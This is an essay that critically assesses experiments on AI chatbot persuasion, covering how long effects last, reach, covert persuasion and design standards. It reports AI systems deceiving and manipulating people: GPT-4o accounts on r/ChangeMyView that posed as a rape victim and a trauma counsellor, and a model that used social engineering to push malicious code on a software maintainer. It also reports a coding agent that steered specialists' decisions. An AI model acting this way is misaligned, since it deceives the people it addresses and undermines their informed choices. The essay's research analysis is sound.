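Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. They argue that little besides the chatbot could have changed people's views in the roughly eight minutes between the first two answers. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a slip in the first answer, which could make the two answers differ without any change of view.

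Comparing the two chatbots' groups directly avoids this problem. It suggests that 26% of the original gap remained, or about three-quarters of a point, which was not distinguishable from zero. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but the estimate of "a third" is less certain than its narrow interval implies.

### Dividing one noisy number by another

Durability is a ratio, so it has the same weakness as the claim that AI was three times as effective as the canvassers. The American voters also said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

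| Outcome | Immediate effect (points) | Effect over a month later (points) | Apparent durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for Harris, pro-Harris chatbot against pro-Trump | 3.06 | 2.97 | 97% |
| Voting for Trump, pro-Trump chatbot against pro-Harris | 2.22 | 0.04 | 2% |

The later effects are too imprecise to show that support for Harris lasted while support for Trump disappeared. Their intervals are 0.44 to 5.50 for Harris and −2.55 to 2.64 for Trump, so the share of the immediate effect that remained could easily be a third or a half in both cases. The immediate and later effects also cover different groups, because the immediate ones include people who didn't return.

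The same problem affects the comparison between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues thought AI's effects might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed with less scrutiny tend not to last as long. They did not observe this pattern, as the AI kept 14% of its effect and humans kept 5%. But dividing the ends of each later interval by the immediate effect gives a range of 3% to 26% for AI and −15% to 26% for humans, so the data can't show which effect fades faster.

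The later effect in points is more useful than the percentage. The AI led by 1.5 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 2.4, which excludes zero. The follow-up was not preregistered, but the researchers reused their preregistered statistical models, which left them less freedom to choose a favorable analysis.

### When a short-lived effect is enough

A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs its effect to last only a day. If 40% of an effect remains after a month, a conversation on the eve of the vote has two and a half times the effect of one held a month earlier. The Dispatches mock election was held at the end of the two weeks of posts, so in this respect it was a reasonable test of a campaign that runs until polling day.

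The advantage of waiting is limited because many people vote early or by post, and rival campaigns would also save their best efforts for the last few days. The figures in the table don't show how much of an effect disappears overnight, which a campaign would need to know if it targeted voters the day before the election. Lin and colleagues couldn't check the effect on real votes either, because they told participants about the experiment before the election to avoid influencing it.

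For one-off actions, it may hardly matter how long the effect lasts. The charity keeps the donation even if the donor loses interest by the next morning, and a fraud victim who has second thoughts an hour later may still have lost the money. Finding no effect after 4.5 months therefore doesn't invalidate the original result, though it is discouraging for a charity that wants people to keep giving.

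Repeated conversations could also make up for fading. Suppose each one adds E points, and a share d of the total remains when the next one takes place. Once the pattern settles, the peak P after each conversation consists of what was left from before plus the new effect:

P = dP + E, so P = E ÷ (1 − d)

If a single conversation raises support by 10 points and 40% of that gain remains after a month, the gain would then be 4 points. With monthly conversations, the gain would eventually reach about 17 points after each one and fall to about 7 before the next.

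This assumes that the fifth conversation works as well as the first. It may work less well, because people's opinions can only shift so far and the chatbot runs out of new arguments. But repetition could help people remember the arguments, so each effect fades more slowly. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect, so a build-up is far from guaranteed. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question to future research. A good test would randomly assign people to one, three or six open conversations on the same issue, then ask everyone for their opinion the same number of weeks after their last conversation.

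## Do effects from paid conversations carry over to ordinary life?

Repeated conversations can only have a cumulative effect if people keep having them. In most of the experiments, researchers paid participants to talk to a chatbot, and the Dispatches participants scrolled through Echo because a production company had asked them to. Voters aren't paid to talk to a campaign's chatbot, so its influence on an election depends on how many people talk to it as well as on how much it persuades each of them.

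### Reach multiplied by effect

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* applies both steps to chatbots. For a whole electorate, the arithmetic is

change in total support = share of voters reached × average effect on those reached

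Suppose a conversation raises support for a party by 10 points among the people who have it, but only 2% of voters would have it in ordinary life. Total support then rises by 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 points. With 10 million voters, that is 20,000 votes, and if they all come from the main rival, the party's lead grows by 40,000. A survey experiment can estimate the 10-point effect, but because it assigns people to the conversation, the share of voters who would otherwise have it must be estimated from other data.

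The 10-point effect may not carry over either. It is an average over everyone the experiment recruited, including people who would have ignored the chatbot at home. If the voters who reply to a party's chatbot mostly support the party already, there are few left to win over, and the effect on them might be 3 points. Total support would then rise by only 0.06 points. If those who reply are mostly curious, undecided voters, the effect could be larger than in the experiment.

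Reach also determines the cost:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one conversation ÷ effect of that conversation

With a 10-point effect, the framework's estimate of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter works out to about $5 to $7 per conversation. Simon points out that this estimate already includes the cost of reaching people. But a campaign would reach the most willing people first, and if later conversations cost $20 each, the cost would rise to $200 per persuaded voter, twice the figure for traditional campaigning.

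### How many people would talk?

A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass by text message in the 2026 American midterm elections. Tadepalli cites one in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports an even lower rate, with only 73 of 8,000 people willing to talk to an AI about politics. Response rates probably vary a lot with the sender and the topic, but 2% doesn't look too pessimistic given either figure.

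Part of the problem may be that people dislike political outreach by AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue, and varied whether the contact was a human or an AI and whether it used persuasion techniques. It reports less favorable reactions both to AI contact and to persuasion techniques. But imagined reactions are only a rough guide to what people do when they receive a real message. According to AIhub, David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments, says it is hard to get people to engage, but he still expects chatbots to become more important in campaigns.

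Many more people take their own political questions to a chatbot. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible British voters just after the July 2024 election. About 41% used chatbots, and a third of those, or 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look into current affairs or political issues before the vote. In answer to a separate question about sources of political information, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television.

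The table applies the formula to these routes. The 10-point effects and the advertisement's 80% reach are assumptions. The 0.7 points is an estimate of how much campaign advertisements shift vote choice, and it is not distinguishable from zero. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* uses this estimate as a benchmark.

| Route | Share reached | Effect on those reached (pp) | Change in total (pp) |
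|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts, everyone who replied | 1.7% | 10 | 0.17 |
| Campaign texts, people who stayed an hour | 0.17% to 0.34% | 10 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Chatbots that voters consulted themselves | 13% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Television advertisement | 80% | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A weak message can therefore do more than a strong one if far more people see it. The 1.3 points would require every chatbot that voters consulted to push the same party as hard as the chatbots in the experiments did. No campaign can arrange that, but a company that owns a popular chatbot could try.

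### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski tested something close to that. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Chatbot for eight weeks | Afterwards | Shift in attitudes | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | Argued against the user's prior view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally | Nothing further | 0.034 SD | 1 pp |
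| Overt persuasion | Unmodified | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 pp |
| Comparison | Unmodified | Nothing further | | |

The overt conversation's effect was 21 times as large when measured in percentage points, but about 11 times as large in standard deviations. The first ratio is less reliable because a figure that rounds to 1 point could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

The covert effect is small but uncertain. If the groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.085 SD, so the covert effect could be between −0.05 and 0.12 SD. Adjusting for people's initial attitudes might narrow that range to between −0.02 and 0.09 SD. Even 0.12 SD would be only a third of the overt effect, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two.

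The average depends on both how often the topic arose and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. If the policy came up with only 9% of users, and the chatbot moved them as far as an overt conversation would have, the average would be about 0.03 SD. A chatbot that steered conversations towards the policy could then be far more effective. If the policy came up with every user, the covert arguments hardly worked, and steering would achieve little. Analysing the users who raised the topic would help to separate these explanations, provided that they were compared with users of the unmodified chatbot who also raised it.

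The two treatments differ in more than exposure. The overt conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument covertly introduced during the second week. The conversation was also more open to demand effects, since participants could see its purpose.

Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into an overt argument. That seems a fair warning against applying a survey effect to a whole electorate. But in their own study, an overtly persuasive conversation had a large effect on people who had just spent eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, so survey experiments may measure the effect of such a conversation fairly well.

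A small effect per user can also add up if many people use the chatbot. If a chatbot used by 41% of voters moved each of them by 1 point in the same direction, total support would change by about 0.4 points, twice the change from the invented campaign's 10-point effect on 2% of voters. But the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each user already believed, so its effects would largely cancel out in a divided public. A company trying to move the public in one direction would have to argue only with people who opposed its position.

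### When the topic always comes up

The experiment covered one economic policy, and its chatbot addressed that policy only after users mentioned it. In some settings the subject always comes up, as when people ask a shopping assistant for a book. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, while the researchers promoted about a fifth of the catalogue. If promotion had no effect, roughly 20% of choices should have been promoted books. With the persuasive chatbot, the share was 55.5% even after a disclosure. Most people care less about which free book they get than about their politics, so this is weak evidence about votes, but it shows that a chatbot can influence choices when the subject is certain to come up.

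An AI can also influence people who delegate work to it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to expand or end a programme. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent favoured were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%.

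Both options were defensible, so going along with the agent was an easy way to save effort, and the specialists may not have been persuaded of anything. The result is the same either way for whoever relies on the recommendation. When the specialists explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Reach also matters much less to a persuader who needs only one person. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in the summer of 2026 a model working on a cyber security challenge used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It cautions that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is. But an attacker who can try thousands of maintainers may be content with a success rate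 that would be too low for an election campaign.

### Looking up politics with a chatbot

After their survey, Luettgau and colleagues ran experiments that resemble ordinary use more closely than a debate does. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy) using a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four topics before and after the research, so the two they hadn't researched served as a control.

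Doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, by 0.26 units (interval 0.19 to 0.32), or about 0.4 points on the 7-point scale. The chatbot and search groups improved by almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.02 units (−0.09 to 0.13). The chatbot group took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the search group.

In a further experiment, 1,711 people each used GPT-4o with either its standard instructions, instructions to be sycophantic by supporting the user's existing view, or instructions to be persuasive by supporting a randomly chosen view. The special instructions made no detectable difference (estimate 0.03 units, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

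This result, which often comforts people who worry about biased chatbots, is weaker than it looks for two reasons. The researchers had decided in advance that any effect within 0.05 units of zero would be negligible, and they noted that the interval for chatbots against search covers that whole range. But an interval shows that a difference is negligible only if it fits inside the range. The interval for the special instructions doesn't fit either, and its upper end is nearly half the benefit of doing the research at all.

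The other reason is that the estimate doesn't account for which side the persuasive chatbot was on. Suppose the chatbot raised agreement with a statement by one point when it argued in favour, and lowered agreement by one point when it argued against. If its side was chosen at random, the average change would be zero, even though the chatbot had moved everyone. So the result is evidence that persuasive instructions didn't leave people much worse informed overall, but not that the chatbot failed to pull them towards its side. Comparing people whose chatbots took opposite sides, as Lin and colleagues did in the election experiments, would have tested whether it pulled them.

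The effect may still have been small. Participants asked their own questions to get facts, which gives a chatbot less opportunity to persuade them than a conversation about whether their views are right. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* likewise found a detectable effect only when models were explicitly instructed to argue a side. In the British survey, 60% of the people who had used chatbots for political information reported no influence on how they intended to vote, but the case of the specialists who rarely mentioned their coding agent suggests that such answers aren't fully reliable.

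### The secret accounts on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich studied people who were neither paid nor asked for consent. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people who post an opinion can award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view, even partly. The researchers posted replies written by GPT-4o without disclosing that an AI wrote them, and counted the deltas those replies earned.

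The 98th-percentile ranking that Linch cites is based on that count. The secrecy ruled out demand effects, but a delta is still self-reported, and nobody checked whether the new view lasted.

The comparison with human users has bigger problems. Posts were not randomly assigned to the AI or a human, so the AI may have replied to easier posts, or replied sooner, when the poster was still reading. Many users reply quickly while doing other things and aren't trying to win deltas. A fair test would have randomly chosen either the AI or a motivated human to answer each post that both were ready to answer. Some posters would also have changed their minds after reading only the other replies, which a control group of posts without an AI reply could have revealed.

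The AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Someone who changes their view about sexual violence after reading a survivor's account has treated the account as evidence, and a human who invented the same story might have persuaded them just as well. The Dispatches deepfakes raised the same problem.

The posters had agreed to argue with strangers, but the researchers enrolled them in an experiment without giving them a chance to refuse. Some may have confided in an invented counsellor or sympathised with an invented victim. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash.

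Linch agrees that the study was unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow research ethics either. That is a fair point about the lying, but the study still doesn't show how often people would encounter such arguments in ordinary life, since r/ChangeMyView is one of the few places where people ask strangers to change their minds.

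### Has anyone seen it happen?

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as in the laboratory, the effect should have been visible in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had caused a late swing towards the Republicans, the party should have done better than its polls. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

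This is reasonable evidence against a huge effect. If AI had moved the whole electorate by 10 points, someone would probably have noticed. But it can't rule out a small one, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and polls miss by several points for many other reasons. An effect of 0.2 points would be a twentieth of that polling error. Even in an ideal experiment, with voters assigned by chance to see a campaign or not, the sample-size formula for 80% power gives

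15.7 / 0.004² ≈ 980,000

voters per group to detect it, because 0.2 points is 0.004 SD of a yes-or-no vote.

The advertisements are also a poor test of chatbots because they are still advertisements, even when made with AI. The natural comparison is with human-made advertisements that cost the same. The text-message chatbots were closer to the experiments, but their main problem was that so few people replied.

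Tadepalli's second example is foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads to real audiences. Many operators had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because no one else did. These cases are fairly convincing evidence about the operations OpenAI caught, but weaker evidence about operations that used models outside OpenAI's control, or that nobody identified because the accounts seemed to belong to ordinary people.

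Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that current AI persuasion lies somewhere between the median human and the median professional. This estimate is consistent with AI beating champion debaters because Linch is rating a much broader ability, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and persuading at scale. A system could easily win text debates and still be mediocre at getting strangers to listen. Simon adds that changing a view someone already holds is another obstacle.

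### Why experiments might aim too low

The experiments may instead underestimate AI's persuasive power. The people Linch cites stress that the practical and ethical rules of a laboratory make it hard to find the limits of a model's persuasive ability. Fraudsters can use a chatbot to threaten people, impersonate their relatives or keep up a false friendship for a year, which researchers can't do to participants. However, inventing information gave the models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* no detectable advantage.

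Safeguards also lower the measured effects. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it almost always refused, so including it in an average across models would understate what a determined persuader could do with a more compliant model. But an estimate of the harm from the chatbots most people use should include the refusals.

Published experiments also lag behind the technology. Linch notes that before June 2026, the studies covered only models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may be more persuasive once a conversation starts, but that won't affect the 98% of voters who don't reply unless the models also get better at starting conversations.

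Most experiments last a single session, whereas some people talk to the same chatbot every day and come to trust it. The eight-week experiment is the best test of longer use so far, but its chatbot was not instructed to build a relationship with people and then use it to persuade them. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years some people may spend with an AI companion.

Experiments usually measure only the effect on the person who talks to the AI, but that person may go on to persuade others. Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts after talking to the AI. Debunking a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while promoting one had little effect, even though both changed beliefs by similar amounts. If real posts follow the same pattern, measuring only the people who talk to the AI would understate the benefit of corrections more than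 the harm of false claims.

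## What should a credible demonstration include?

The table below grades four tests of AI persuasion on eight points that can distort a result. The Project Debater column covers the 2019 debate on preschools. The last two columns cover the comparison of AI with expert humans, by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the eight-week experiment, by Kalla and two colleagues.

| | Dispatches | Project Debater | Expert comparison | Eight-week experiment |
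|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Unclear: six households per party, no lottery reported | Poor: everyone heard both speakers | Good: random, as each person arrived | Good: random |
| Comparison | Fair: two opposed feeds, no neutral one | Poor: one opponent, no separate audience | Good: neutral chat and several kinds of human | Good: unmodified chatbot |
| Sample | Poor: 25 people, two campaigns | Poor: about 800 people, but one debate | Good: 6,923 people, 10 policies | Fair: 3,160 people, but one policy |
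| Participants | Poor: undecided voters from one town | Poor: guests at a technology event | Fair: paid panel members | Fair: people willing to use a supplied chatbot |
| Demand | Fair: cover story, but one-sided posts | Poor: open contest at the company's own event | Fair: partner's identity hidden, aim obvious | Good for the covert arguments, fair for the overt ones |
| Outcome | Poor: forced choice in a mock ballot | Poor: vote on a motion | Fair: ratings, and gifts of up to £1 | Fair: stated attitudes |
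| Follow-up | Poor: none | Poor: none | Good: up to 10 months later | Fair: measured after eight weeks of use |
| Setting | Fair: two weeks on a purpose-built app | Fair: a real debate, but no real decision | Poor: paid text chats with strangers | Good: everyday chatbot use |

Adding up the grades would mislead, because a good grade on one point can't make up for a poor one on another. If the Dispatches producers matched feeds to people's existing leanings, two weeks on a realistic app would not make the result credible. The two 2026 studies have different strengths, and neither measured votes.

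### Standards that match the claim

How rigorous a test needs to be depends on the claim. Turner could show without a control group that safeguards on the leading image services delayed him by only half a day, but he would have needed one to show that his images changed anyone's vote.

The next table sets a minimum for five common claims. The last three also require everything listed for the second.

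| Claim | Minimum design | Wording it permits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This can happen" | A full record of one real case, with the tools and prompts | "We made this fake in a day, and one viewer believed it" | Proposed here |
| "AI caused this change" | Random assignment to the AI or a neutral alternative, one main outcome named in advance, and enough people to detect the smallest change worth reporting | "This chatbot raised support by 5 points on average among these participants" | Established experimental practice |
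| "AI beats humans" | A randomly assigned group that meets human persuaders, with their pay, preparation and limits described | "This model out-persuaded these canvassers by text" | Direct comparison: published. At least 20 persuaders: proposed here |
| "AI changes behaviour" | A real act with some cost, offered to every group in the same way | "Ten more people in every hundred signed a real petition" | Measuring acts: published. Identical offers: proposed here |
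| "AI could sway an election" | Estimates of reach, of the effect on the people reached, and of what remains on polling day | "If 1% to 5% of voters used it, it might move between 750 and 50,000 votes" | Counting reach: published. Reporting the full range: proposed here |

The published standard for comparing AI with humans comes from the inclusion rules of a meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, who accepted only studies with a direct comparison, independent observations and enough statistics to calculate an effect. Of the 49 papers they read in full, they excluded 38 for their design and 4 for missing statistics. Some of the 38 may have been good studies of a different question. The missing statistics are harder to excuse, since a table of averages, standard deviations and group sizes takes only a few lines.

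The minimum of 20 persuaders is a rule of thumb. Even if persuaders differ by a standard deviation of 5 points, having 20 of them keeps the standard error from sampling persuaders to about 1.1 points. That is tolerable when the AI leads by 5 points, but not when it leads by 1.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* recommends that researchers measure behaviour whenever they want to know about behaviour. One of its results supports testing petitions for several causes. In the first experiment, persuaded participants clicked more often in a tedious task that raised money for the petition's sponsor, but this effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

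The election claim is the hardest to support. The standard of counting reach as well as effect comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, but each number is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. Suppose that 1% to 5% of voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot, that it would move them by 3 to 10 points, and that 25% to 100% of the effect would remain on polling day. The change in total support is then somewhere between

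0.01 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.0075 points

and

0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5 points

Among 10 million voters, that is between 750 and 50,000 votes. If a producer reports only the upper figure, viewers will badly misjudge how uncertain the estimate is, even though the producer isn't lying.

### The television experiment with a control group

A new version of the Dispatches experiment could keep the social media app and change almost everything else. The producers would recruit one person per household and randomly assign each person one of three feeds. The first would contain AI-made posts in favour of a policy. The second would contain the same number of posts making the same claims, written and illustrated by people without AI. The third would be neutral. Comparing the first and third feeds would show whether the AI-made campaign worked, and comparing the first and second would show whether AI made it more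 effective.

Everyone would rate the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. If ratings have an SD of 30, a difference of 5 points is a sixth of an SD, and the usual formula for 80% power gives

15.7 ÷ (5/30)² ≈ 565 people per group

If the first rating has a correlation of 0.8 with the second, adjusting for it cuts the number of people needed to about 200. Other questions require more people, even with this adjustment.

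| Question | Difference to detect (points) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Do the AI posts work better than neutral ones? | 5 | 200 |
| Do they work better than the human-made posts? | 3 | 565 |
| Is there an effect a month later, if 40% survives? | 2 | 1,270 |
| Is there an effect ten months later, if 14% survives? | 0.7 | 10,400 |

Three groups of 565 people, about 1,700 in total, would be enough to answer the first two questions. At £12 an hour, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues paid, one hour from every participant would cost about £20,000 in total, before fees and staff.

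The ten-month follow-up is probably impractical. If 31% of people didn't return, as in the expert comparison, the producers would have to start with about 15,100 people per group to finish with 10,400. Even 10,400 is optimistic, because it depends on people's first ratings predicting their answers equally well ten months later. If the correlation fell to 0.6, each group would need about 18,500 people at the end. A broadcaster would do better to follow people for a month, or to say that nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

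Small trials can be enough when the effect is huge, but people producing a demonstration can't count on an effect that large. Herdagdelen and colleagues needed only 50 specialists because the coding agent's preference changed the chance of choosing an option by 72 percentage points.

Testing a single policy would still be too narrow. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr drew four policies from each of 15 areas, including Labour-leaning and Conservative-leaning ones, and their full warning reduced persuasion on all 60. They chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. That was sensible for testing a warning, but it means the 12.6-point shift they found without a warning isn't typical of British policies in general. A programme designed to measure how persuasive AI usually is would have to choose its topics at random.

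### Choosing whom to film

Television viewers need individual people to follow, and footage of 1,700 people filling in a questionnaire would not hold their attention. The producers could film a dozen of the trial's participants, four from each group, and broadcast the results for all 1,700.

They should choose the dozen by lot before seeing any results. With an SD of 30 and a correlation of 0.8, individual changes between the two ratings have an SD of

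30 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 19 points

If the AI posts raise support by 5 points on average and the neutral posts have no effect, about 40% of the people who saw the AI posts will still finish with lower support than they started with, and half of the neutral group will finish with higher support. An editor who picks clips after the trial could therefore convincingly make the AI posts look irresistible or useless, or make the neutral posts look persuasive.

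Filming may change people's answers, so the main analysis should exclude the dozen participants who are filmed. The film should show at least one of them from the neutral group. Someone who changed his mind without seeing any persuasive posts would explain the need for a control group better than a narrator could.

The broadcaster should also commit in advance to publishing the full results, even if the AI posts turn out to have no effect.

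### Consent and debriefing

Participants can consent to persuasion without knowing every detail. Researchers can tell them that an AI may try to change their views, that some information must be withheld until the end, and that they can leave at any time.

It's unclear how much such a notice would weaken the effect. In *Just the facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to how well it debunked conspiracy theories. The estimated loss was 1.8 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 6.1 to a gain of 2.5. A loss of 6 points would be more than half of the effect, so the result is compatible with the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found for political arguments. Their card was also more detailed. A programme could give half its participants a fuller notice and report the results for both groups.

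Debriefing has to correct specific falsehoods, because participants may not have noticed them. In the expert comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". A general warning that some claims may have been false would leave participants to guess which ones. Specific corrections can work well. Costello and colleagues used them to reverse the conspiracy beliefs their chatbot had encouraged. But some Dispatches participants said they were still angry after the reveal, so researchers should ask for participants' views again after the debriefing to check that it worked.

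Once researchers correct a falsehood, they can no longer use a follow-up survey to measure how long people would have believed it. If they wait a month to correct it, people spend that month believing it. The fairest solution is to correct false claims the same day and measure durability only for accurate arguments. Researchers should not use fakes of real politicians in election campaigns. Invented politicians would be safer, though people know nothing about them and may be easier to influence.

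Experiments that measure real behaviour also have consequences outside the study. The estimated effects imply that the two petition experiments produced roughly 2,400 signatures that people would not otherwise have given. Participants consented to the study and learned its purpose afterwards, but the chatbots' aim was hidden from them during the conversation. The petitions supported causes such as protecting trees, and the same procedure would be much harder to defend with a petition to ban a religious building.

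A university ethics committee and a review board at the UK's AI Security Institute approved the expert comparison. A production company without its own ethics committee could work with a university that has one.

### Plans, prompts and transcripts

Preregistration matters most when a study could present any of many results as its main finding. In the peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one reviewer counted more than 40 outcome models with no correction for multiple tests. Forty independent tests of effects that don't exist would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of producing at least one significant result. The researchers replied that a study with one main hypothesis doesn't need such a correction. That is fair for the main result, which is much too far from zero to come from repeated testing, but not for the smaller comparisons between topics and kinds of voter.

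Exploratory analysis is fine if someone then tests its findings. The petition researchers examined the correlation between opinions and signatures in their first experiment without having planned to, then preregistered that analysis for the second.

A registered report goes further, because a journal reviews the design before anyone collects data and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Nai and Vargiu, two reviewers of the election experiments, saw the confusing midpoint of the candidate scale only after thousands of people had answered the question, and they thought this problem was a good argument for registered reports.

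Other researchers also need the prompts, the settings and the exact version of the model. "ChatGPT" is a product that has run many models, and two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Even a cap on message length can matter. When Dementaviciute and colleagues removed one from an automated test, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old one.

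Publishing transcripts is more difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues published their data, their code and 24 of their almost 19,000 conversations. They withheld the rest because the conversations often contain personal information, and because transcripts labelled with how much each person's opinion changed could be used to train a more persuasive AI. Both reasons are good, but without the transcripts outsiders can't check how the researchers counted factual claims, which is central to their explanation of the AI's advantage. Letting a few independent researchers read the transcripts on a secure computer would solve most of the problem.

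Rerunning a study's code can catch calculation errors. Nai and Vargiu did this for the American election experiments and reproduced the main results. A replication collects new data, ideally with a different team, recruitment panel and chat platform. This independence matters in AI persuasion research because overlapping teams ran several of the largest British studies on the same panel. When Chen and colleagues tested the facts-first instruction in the US, its overall advantage disappeared.

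### Regulators and developers

Providers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation. They also commit to evaluations that support their conclusions about cause and effect, produce results that hold outside the test conditions, and can be reproduced. Under the code, each provider chooses its own persuasion test.

Automated tests easily meet the last requirement, since a developer can run the same simulated conversation a thousand times. The second is harder to meet, because a simulated person may not respond as real people do. Published tests also differ on which of the strongest models is most persuasive, so a provider could honestly report a low score that another test would contradict.

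Dementaviciute and colleagues suggest that regulators ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. Published work often leaves the last question unanswered. Of the seven academic studies whose tests they adapted, five didn't mention refusals. They also recommend using several tasks that match the risk, reporting how closely scores follow general capability, and checking results against human judgements. Unlike outside researchers, developers can test a model both before and after its final safety training, which lets them measure what it is able to do separately from its willingness to do it when asked.

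Developers vary widely in what they publish. OpenAI included MakeMePay and MakeMeSay in the 2024 system card (the safety document released with a model) for its o1 model. In 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to the capabilities it evaluates before releasing a model. Its researchers' nine experiments give full counts for beliefs and actions in three countries. These experiments would meet the standard for "AI caused this change", with one-sided information cards as the comparison. Anthropic's trial with 50 specialists would also meet it for influence over analytical decisions.

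None of these tests would support a claim about an election. They could still justify safeguards, since a developer doesn't need to know how many votes a model could shift before stopping it from inventing evidence.

### Do strict standards delay warnings?

Models change every few months, so a rough study of a current model may be more useful than a perfect study of last year's. Several of the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested were out of date by the time they finished their ten-month follow-up.

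Random assignment and a large sample don't take long. The first petition experiment collected 8,000 responses in six days in September 2025. The second collected almost 10,000 in 13 days in March 2026, and the paper appeared in April. Dispatches tested its 25 voters in April 2024 and broadcast the result at the end of June, so the second experiment reached the public at least as quickly with almost 400 times as many responses. The researchers already had a working platform. A producer starting from nothing would need more time, but could borrow both the platform and the expertise.

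Journals are much slower. The American election experiment ended in November 2024, its reviewers were still writing reports the following April, and *Nature* published it in December 2025. Researchers can avoid most of that delay by releasing a preprint with the immediate results and adding the follow-up results later. Developers could also preregister one protocol and repeat it for each new model. With a first rating and about 200 people per group, each repeat would be cheap enough to run before a release.

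The objection is strongest for harms that a single success can cause. If a model persuades one software maintainer to accept malicious code, the people responsible for that software should act before anyone runs a controlled study. A documented case meets the first standard in the table, which is enough to justify a warning that this can happen, but not to estimate how often it will. A government deciding whether to restrict chatbots during an election, however, can usually wait the few weeks it takes to find out whether they change people's views.
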